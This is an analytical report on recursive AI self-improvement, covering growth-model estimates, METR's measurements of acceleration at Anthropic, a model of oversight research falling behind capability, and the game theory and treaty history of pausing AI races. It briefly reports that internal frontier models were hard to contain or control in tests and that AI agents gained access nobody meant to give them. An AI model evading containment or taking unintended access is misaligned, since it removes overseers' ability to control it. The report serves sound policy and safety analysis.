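Whether progress would speed up at all after full automation depends on λ and β. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past growth in research effort with past improvements in three areas of AI. Their central estimates of λ/β range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent credible intervals are much wider (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last rules out fading progress.

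The table's bottom row gives averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. At these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31 percent, so the growth rate increases tenfold after roughly eight and a half doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 24 percent less time than the one before, nine doublings take about 17 months. AI would then make a year of today's progress in about five weeks.

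The 17 months start only when AI does all of the research, which it does not yet do. The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that doubling the workforce more than doubles its output. The standard model assumes that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which is still very fast, so the ratio matters more than this correction.

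The ratio could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who published papers, which is a rough guide to work inside secretive companies. Compute also grew quickly over the same years, and some software ideas help only on very large computers. An estimate that attributes gains from added compute to those ideas is too high for a world with a fixed supply of chips. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which have recently been large, and this omission could make them too low.

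Li and colleagues illustrate the effect of this uncertainty with a probability curve that matches the first of the three intervals. The curve gives a 74 percent chance that λ/β is above 1. In half of those cases, the equation reaches its limit within about 17 months of full automation, but in 15 percent of them it takes more than five years.

Even a high ratio would not be enough if research ran short of something other than labour. The most obvious candidate is compute, which 11 of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues named as a constraint. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Better software alone could cause an explosion if small experiments predict what will work at full size, but the limited data suggest it cannot if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers already make some predictions from small experiments,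 but nobody outside the companies knows how far they can extend them.

Training data might also run short, at least outside fields such as mathematics where a computer can check the answers. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Training runs that take three months or more also limit progress, though developers might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model.

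### What had sped up by late 2026

METR made the most detailed outside attempt to measure whether the loop has begun. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Their main measure was the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

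METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably helped start it. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent progress from speeding up further. That finding matters more for the future than the 1.9 figure, but outsiders can't examine it properly because METR had to leave out most of its best evidence.

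The effect looks smaller across the industry, with METR's figure falling to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up from AI, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its capability index had risen steadily, and the laboratory attributed its newest model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. The next month its chief called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He gave no figures to settle the difference, and may have been describing newer work or using the term more loosely.

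In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra explains why doubling the rate of AI progress at Anthropic would require research labour to speed up by much more than two times. Suppose progress normally comes equally from more compute and better software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Software research also needs experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of three, or ninefold. Cotra estimates that the required speedup is four to nine times, rising to about ten after several months as researchers use up the easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold gain.

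Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But if a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the pace, further gains may speed up progress less than people expect. If the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, making it ten times as fast takes a hundred times the labour. AI might well supply that much labour, but companies would need enough chips both to run the AI researchers and to test their ideas.

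OpenAI's pretraining loss shows a sharper change, but its cause is less clear. OpenAI tested 13 of its models on the same sample of its own code, which was not in their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the models' loss, a logarithmic measure of their errors, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. gw's explanation is that OpenAI applied two years of accumulated research at once. The timing fits, because the break coincides with a model code-named Spud, which an OpenAI executive described in those terms. The later gains came over five or six months, long enough for one or two large training runs. Human researchers could have done most of the work behind such a jump, so it is weak evidence that AI has begun to improve itself.

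General measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR tentatively attributed the discrepancy to differences in how well models use long outputs. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, while in a capability test the model may write thousands of words before answering. A company could therefore make rapid progress on loss without an equal gain on capability tests.

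An earlier study suggests that some of the acceleration came from a single change of method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Companies can introduce such a method only once, whereas a feedback loop would keep producing new ones.

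### How early anyone could tell

Real progress arrives as separate ideas, some of which take much longer than others. In October 2026, Li and colleagues built this into a model in which improvements arrive at random and each one makes the next likely to come sooner. An observer watching them arrive must decide whether progress is accelerating or merely exponential, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. The table uses the average λ and β from the previous estimates and measures time from full automation.

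| Size of each improvement | Improvements the observer must see | Average time to a decision | Average time left before the model's singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress comes in many small steps, the observer can recognise an explosion with most of the time still left, but if it comes in a few large ones, the observer can recognise it only when almost no time is left. The test also assumes that the observer sees every improvement, knows the original rate and knows how strongly each idea would speed up the next. A government would have none of this information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, could conclude only that Anthropic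 had plausibly crossed its threshold by 15 July, almost four months earlier, although METR had far better access than most governments.

A slow response has to start before the evidence is clear. Li and colleagues model improvements that each double AI capability. They calculate that a twelve-month response has a 95 percent chance of finishing before the singularity only if it begins while a doubling still takes at least 5.6 months. Their example begins at full automation, when a doubling takes 4.5 months. A government that waited until then would be too late for a 95 percent chance, though its chance would still be 86 percent. The singularity is itself a late deadline, because AI would become dangerous well before its progress became infinite.

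The same paper models a race between capability and oversight, meaning people's ability to align, monitor and control AI. In the model, a company gives a fixed share of its AI labour to oversight research, which has its own values of λ and β. If λ − β is smaller for oversight than for capability, oversight keeps falling further behind, whether its share is 5 percent or 50 percent. The share affects the final balance only if λ − β is exactly the same for both.

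Li and colleagues warn against concluding that spending on safety is useless. A larger share can gain time and leave oversight in a better position on any given date. That position may be what matters, since real progress will stop short of infinity. The result shows why a company should measure whether its safety research is getting harder, as well as how much it spends. A company could also increase the share as its AI improves. On the averages above, giving 47 percent of AI labour to other work at ten times today's capability, and 85 percent at a thousand times, would turn the explosion into exponential growth, though oversight could still fall behind.

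### The case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most systematic objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that a claim this extraordinary needs very strong evidence, and that Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did not supply it. He also argues that ideas get harder to find, that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole, that hardware will reach physical limits, and that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources spent on it.

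Computer chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. By 2014, keeping up the usual rate of improvement took about 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. But chip density doubled about 21 times over those years, while research effort doubled only about four times. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort, far above the level needed for an explosion. The ratio includes money spent on equipment, so it overstates what extra labour alone could do. Even so, progress can continue without slowing as ideas get much harder to find, provided the number of researchers grows quickly enough.

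Chess seems to support Thorstad's point about slow gains in intelligence, because programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate while their computing power grew exponentially. Ord replies that the rating scale is logarithmic. A program that gains 100 points a year multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8 each year, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because nobody has shown that AI companies can overcome the limits on experiments and training time, and a twofold speed-up falls far short of what his opponents predict.

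In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but expect the change to take decades. A new method has to become a useful product, and people then have to reorganise their work around it. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories. Hospitals and airlines will be slower still, because mistakes there can kill people and regulators demand proof of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very clever system has only the access people give it, so people can control it without out-thinking it.

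This argument is strong for hospitals but weaker for AI laboratories, because a developer can use a new model in its own research the day it is ready. Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it in little over a year. AI research could therefore cross its thresholds quickly while the rest of the economy barely changed. The attack on Hugging Face also showed that AI agents can gain access nobody meant to give them.

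El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that AI showed no sustained self-improvement from 2023 to 2025. People had devised every major advance, attempts at self-improvement had soon levelled off, and loss had followed a smooth curve. Annual research spending had grown from $52 billion to $250 billion, while the annual gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6.

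Several of these points are out of date as of 2026. OpenAI's loss curve now has a clear break, whatever caused it, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. The MMLU figures were weak evidence even in 2025, because the best models were already close to full marks and had little room to improve. El Louadi is still right that nobody has documented an AI system improving itself for long without people. In August, Claude did none of Anthropic's measured research entirely on its own.

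More recently, Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that companies train models heavily on tasks with answers a computer can check, then measure progress on similar tasks. Better benchmark scores may therefore be weak evidence of progress on research that has no answer key. He cites a study that gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents built working experiments but kept following approaches that had clearly failed. Salvaggio adds that thousands of copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas, which would mean a low λ in the growth model.

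Probably the best current argument for a longer gap is that having good ideas may be harder to automate than carrying them out. Researchers made this distinction in 15 of Field and colleagues' interviews, and often expected the ideas to be harder. The proofs of 2026 only partly weaken the argument, because the most famous of them answered questions that people had already chosen.

### Why sceptics prefer ordinary resilience

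Someone who expects slow change will see less need for a worldwide compute cap or a guardian AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Governments would fund better software security and public health, protect whistleblowers, collect incident reports and keep society from depending on one system. Most of these measures would be useful even if forecasts of superintelligence proved completely wrong.

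They also think special safeguards could make people less safe. If only a few approved companies are allowed to hold powerful models, those companies gain power, and one theft or failure affects everyone. El Louadi similarly worries that talk of extinction lets leading companies present themselves as the only responsible developers while officials neglect lost jobs, biased systems and the concentration of computing power.

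Resilience works when each harm is small enough to repair. A country can recover from a cyberattack and then fix the flaw, but it could not recover from losing control of a system that then prevented any correction. A longer gap between thresholds would give people more chances to learn from smaller failures first. Some measures help whether the gap is long or short. A factory that can make a new vaccine in weeks is useful against a natural epidemic, and would be more useful if AI shortened the time needed to design a virus.

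### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about quantities that AI companies could measure.

| Measurement | Would suggest a longer gap | Would suggest a shorter gap |
|---|---|---|
| Generation time, for main training and later training separately | It stays at several months | It falls with each generation |
| Compute needed for useful experiments | It rises with the largest training runs | Small experiments reliably predict large ones |
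| Progress when AI labour grows but compute does not | Extra labour soon adds little | Extra labour keeps adding as much |
| Open-ended research, from question to conclusion | Agents keep pursuing failed approaches | Agents do as well as good researchers |
| Pace at several developers once compute growth slows | It returns to the old rate | It stays high or rises |

Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times. The third measurement would be the most informative, but it would need an experiment. A company could give similar research teams the same supply of chips and different amounts of AI labour, and compare what they achieved. Past records can't separate the effects of AI labour and chips well, because companies increased both at once.

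None of these results would be final. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns may rise or fall later. When λ and β are nearly equal, a small error in either can change the forecast from fading to accelerating. Repeated measurements would be much more useful than a single estimate because they would show whether returns were rising or falling.

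Companies would also have to agree on what counts as progress. Ord warns against relying on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, because it could become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on one kind of work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefers a measure based on pretraining loss. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers could compare it and build shared safety standards on it. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's curve but warned about the measure's limits. Lorica (2026) gives an example of these limits in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the difference came from later training.

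## Would rival states and companies keep to limits?

Developers could agree on how to measure progress and still refuse to slow down. Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that work on superhuman machines would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He thought advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also expected competition to undermine safety rules, because a machine bound by strict enough rules would be less capable than an unbound one. If he was right, neither a halt nor a check at each threshold would last.

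In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a race of this kind between two countries, with made-up payoffs. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4. A lone racer gets all of that 4 if it survives, and each country can expect half if both make the same choice. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. A lone racer can therefore expect 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, and the country that pauses can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

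| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5 each | A 0.6, B 3.2 |
| A races | A 3.2, B 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both kept to limits. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein describe between humans and AIs, and it captures Vinge's objection well.

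### How much fear it takes

Vinge's argument is weakest where he mentions deadly fear, because such fear would change a government's payoffs. If both countries put the risk from a lone racer at 35 percent instead of 20, racing alone would be worth 2.45, slightly less than the 2.5 from a joint pause. Neither would then want to break a pause that the other was keeping. Each would still race if it expected the other to, since waiting would be worth only 0.45.

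Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this situation a trust dilemma. They argue that it follows from the usual reason for racing, which is that superintelligence could overwhelm a nuclear-armed rival. A system that powerful could also destroy the country that built it if that country lost control, and the rival might attack the data centres before the project was finished.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if catastrophe is *n* times as bad as winning is good, a joint pause becomes stable once the chance of catastrophe passes 1/(*n* + 1). The threshold is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. One reader replied that leaders might value winning more than this suggests, because the first person to get superintelligence might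 hope to escape death from old age.

The answer also depends on who is ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a country which wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control. (Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.) With one of their settings for technical uncertainty, and with everything going to the winner, their formulas give these results:

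| Position | Keeps a joint pause if losing control is at least | Pauses even if the rival races if it is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal rivals | 1.6 times as bad as winning is good | 8.9 times |
| Leader with a 90 percent chance of winning | Any level | 1.0 times |
| Its rival | 3.7 times | 16.8 times |

A clear leader would therefore stop long before its rival did. Between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the follower keeps racing, so the country that is behind may be harder to persuade.

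*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches Vinge's conclusion by defining a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under that definition, a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But the formula leaves out any disaster that would harm both countries, which is the main point in dispute. The paper argues more convincingly that defeat by a rival looks like a more immediate threat than losing control of AI.

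Fear can also push a country to race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 percent chance that their own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, they will build. To hold back, they would need some reason to believe that China would stop too.

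### Inspections, penalties and a smaller prize

In the original table, a country that breaks a joint pause gets 3.2 instead of 2.5, a gain of 0.7. A guaranteed penalty larger than 0.7 would remove the temptation, but nobody can impose a fine on a superpower. The realistic penalty is that the other country starts racing too, which reduces the cheat's payoff to 1.0. If the chance of being caught in time is 32 percent, a cheat can expect about 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5, no more than it would get by keeping to the pause.

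Inspectors could therefore deter a rational government while missing most violations. But if a government cheated anyway, it would succeed about two times in three. Reducing that to one time in ten would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for in Gan's example. This is a serious weakness if one successful violation could make people lose control of AI permanently.

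Making victory less valuable would also help. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that joint caution is stable if

*c* > (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

Here *c* is the harm both countries suffer if either rushes, *A* is the reward for finishing first, and *B* is the reward for finishing second. The chance that a cautious country still beats one that rushes is *x*. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, the harm must exceed 2.4. Promising the loser a larger share of the medicines and income raises *B* to 6 and halves the required harm to 1.2. But the loser would need to trust the promise, which a country with superintelligence could easily break.

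The same researchers consider what happens when countries make the choice repeatedly. Each may hold back because it expects the other to retaliate in the next round. But the game ends when someone builds the system, so the threat of retaliation weakens as that moment approaches, and restraint would be hardest to keep when it mattered most.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Even a pause that both countries respect becomes less stable if chips continue to accumulate. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped. If compute doubles every six months, the follower could overtake in only 8.6 months after a year of pausing and 5.7 months after two years, even though the visible gap between the countries is unchanged. The countries then need more monitoring because they have less time to detect cheating. After 18.9 months, the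 monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them.

Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures come from invented payoffs, but the direction of the effect seems right. *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a five-year pause, so its supporters would need a way to make the agreement last longer. Limiting chip production would do so most directly. Joint safety research would also help because it makes the pause more valuable to both sides. In Gan's example, it extends the agreement to 25.5 months.

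### Germ weapons, nuclear tests and the ozone layer

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing or stockpiling germ weapons but included no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that they would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

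AI has the same difficulties. The same equipment can do permitted and forbidden work, and an inspector who looks closely enough to tell them apart may learn valuable secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that this makes a treaty on all AI unlikely, but they think a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian work. That is harder to believe now than in 2024, because the companies with the most advanced models sell closely related ones to the public. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Katzke and Futerman are right that a huge data centre is hard to hide, but a satellite picture doesn't show what its chips are calculating.

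Countries kept to nuclear test limits more reliably because they could detect many violations from a distance. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests, partly because they couldn't agree on how many inspections they would need to tell small explosions from earthquakes. The United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than a thousand tests underground. If an AI treaty limited only the main training run, developers might similarly move their effort into later training or running more copies of a model.

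A second agreement, from 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it, partly because the rock at the main Soviet site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada and made explosions look larger. In 1988 each country measured a test at the other's site, and the treaty came into force two years later. A cap on compute would need similar joint measurements, because otherwise a country that complied could appear to be exceeding the limit.

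The most hopeful precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, which every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Chemical companies could make affordable substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer, members restricted trade with outsiders, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. AI is similar in that a few companies make the essential equipment and everyone shares the harm, but the most capable general AI has no proven substitute. Aguirre's Tool AI is meant to be one, and a ban would be far easier to keep if Tool AI earned nearly as much money.

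Countries also had time to correct violations of the ozone treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again, and the damage was small enough for the ozone layer to keep recovering. If cheating on a limit for superintelligence went undetected for several years, people might no longer be able to correct it.

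### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train any model until it could ensure adequate protections. Anthropic later wrote that it had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy its policy. It had also expected that some later protections would be too difficult for one company, and hoped governments would be coordinating by then. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months, but governments moved slowly.

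Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, and gave several reasons. Its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. American politics had turned against regulation. Some protections, such as securing a model against the most capable state hackers, also seemed impossible for one company to achieve alone. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

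*Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors continued. Vinge had raised the same objection, which the company had hoped to disprove. The change makes other companies' promises less believable, since a rival has little reason to rely on a commitment that its maker can withdraw when it becomes a disadvantage.

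In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI. It said it expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it, though "expect" commits the company to little. In a trust dilemma, a conditional offer makes more sense than an unconditional promise because it gives rivals a reason to join. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause would have to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as an example of successful verification, and added that such systems had taken decades to build.

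Critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Nolan notes that the statement came a week after the company had filed confidential paperwork to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused the company of using safety rules to hold back rivals, which it denies. Rivals who believe these criticisms will be less willing to join a joint pause, though neither criticism shows that one would fail. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that in September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Musk and Altman said they agreed. None of them could yet check what the others were doing.

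By November, some of the pressure came from inside the companies. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

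Six days later Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models without waiting for its rivals. The company gave up some commercial advantage by doing this, which is evidence against the simplest version of Vinge's argument. The pause did not cover development, so it is weaker evidence about whether companies would limit that. If every company kept its best models private, rivals would find it harder to tell who was ahead, and might race because they feared they were behind.

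### Where governments stand

President Trump's remarks on limiting AI in November 2026 were mixed. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

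That same day he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where the two agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but not how to define it, which a treaty would have to do. In September their governments had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Regular talks could help each side learn what the other fears, but they fall far short of inspections.

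China says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Its foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun has also called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", as quoted in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). His call matters because a trust dilemma exists only if both China and the United States fear losing control. Yet a day earlier, Guo had answered the American executives' call for a slowdown with a warning against "fear-mongering". Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that he later also welcomed direct talks with Washington. On 16 November, EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026) reported another call from Beijing for international cooperation. None of these statements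 commits China to accepting a cap or foreign inspectors.

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a speech the government published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both China and the United States, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot force members to comply, and the four subjects do not include a limit on how capable AI may become.

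The United States already has a way to slow Chinese AI development without China's consent. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to this computing power, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

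The models differ on whether the rule helps. In Gan's model, a slower follower needs longer to catch up, which gives the leader more time to detect cheating. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a follower that is far behind has more reason to race while the leader pauses. The rule also encourages China to make its own chips or buy smuggled ones, and inspectors would then lose the sales records that help them find large clusters. It might be most useful in negotiations, where Washington could offer to relax it for data centres that both countries can inspect.

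### Signs that restraint is holding or failing

Promises and summit statements are easy to make, so the best evidence that rivals would keep to limits would be a country or company giving up something valuable. The United States and China could exchange lists of their largest data centres and let each other inspect a few. A second leading company could hold back a finished model, or Anthropic could maintain its pause while losing customers to a rival. The Manchester Compact would be stronger evidence if its final text included a measurable limit and named an organisation to check it, and if both the United States and China signed.

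A violation could also be encouraging, depending on the response. If investigators found an unlisted cluster and its owner opened it to inspection, the agreement would have survived its first test. If the other country responded by secretly expanding its own training, the agreement would be failing even if nobody formally withdrew. It would also be a bad sign if Anthropic resumed releases soon after a rival's launch without explaining what had become safer, or if either government ended the AI talks over an unrelated dispute about trade or Taiwan.

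If a year passed without major new models, developers might have slowed down, or they might be keeping their best systems for themselves. To find out which, governments would need to know how much computing power developers were still using for training.
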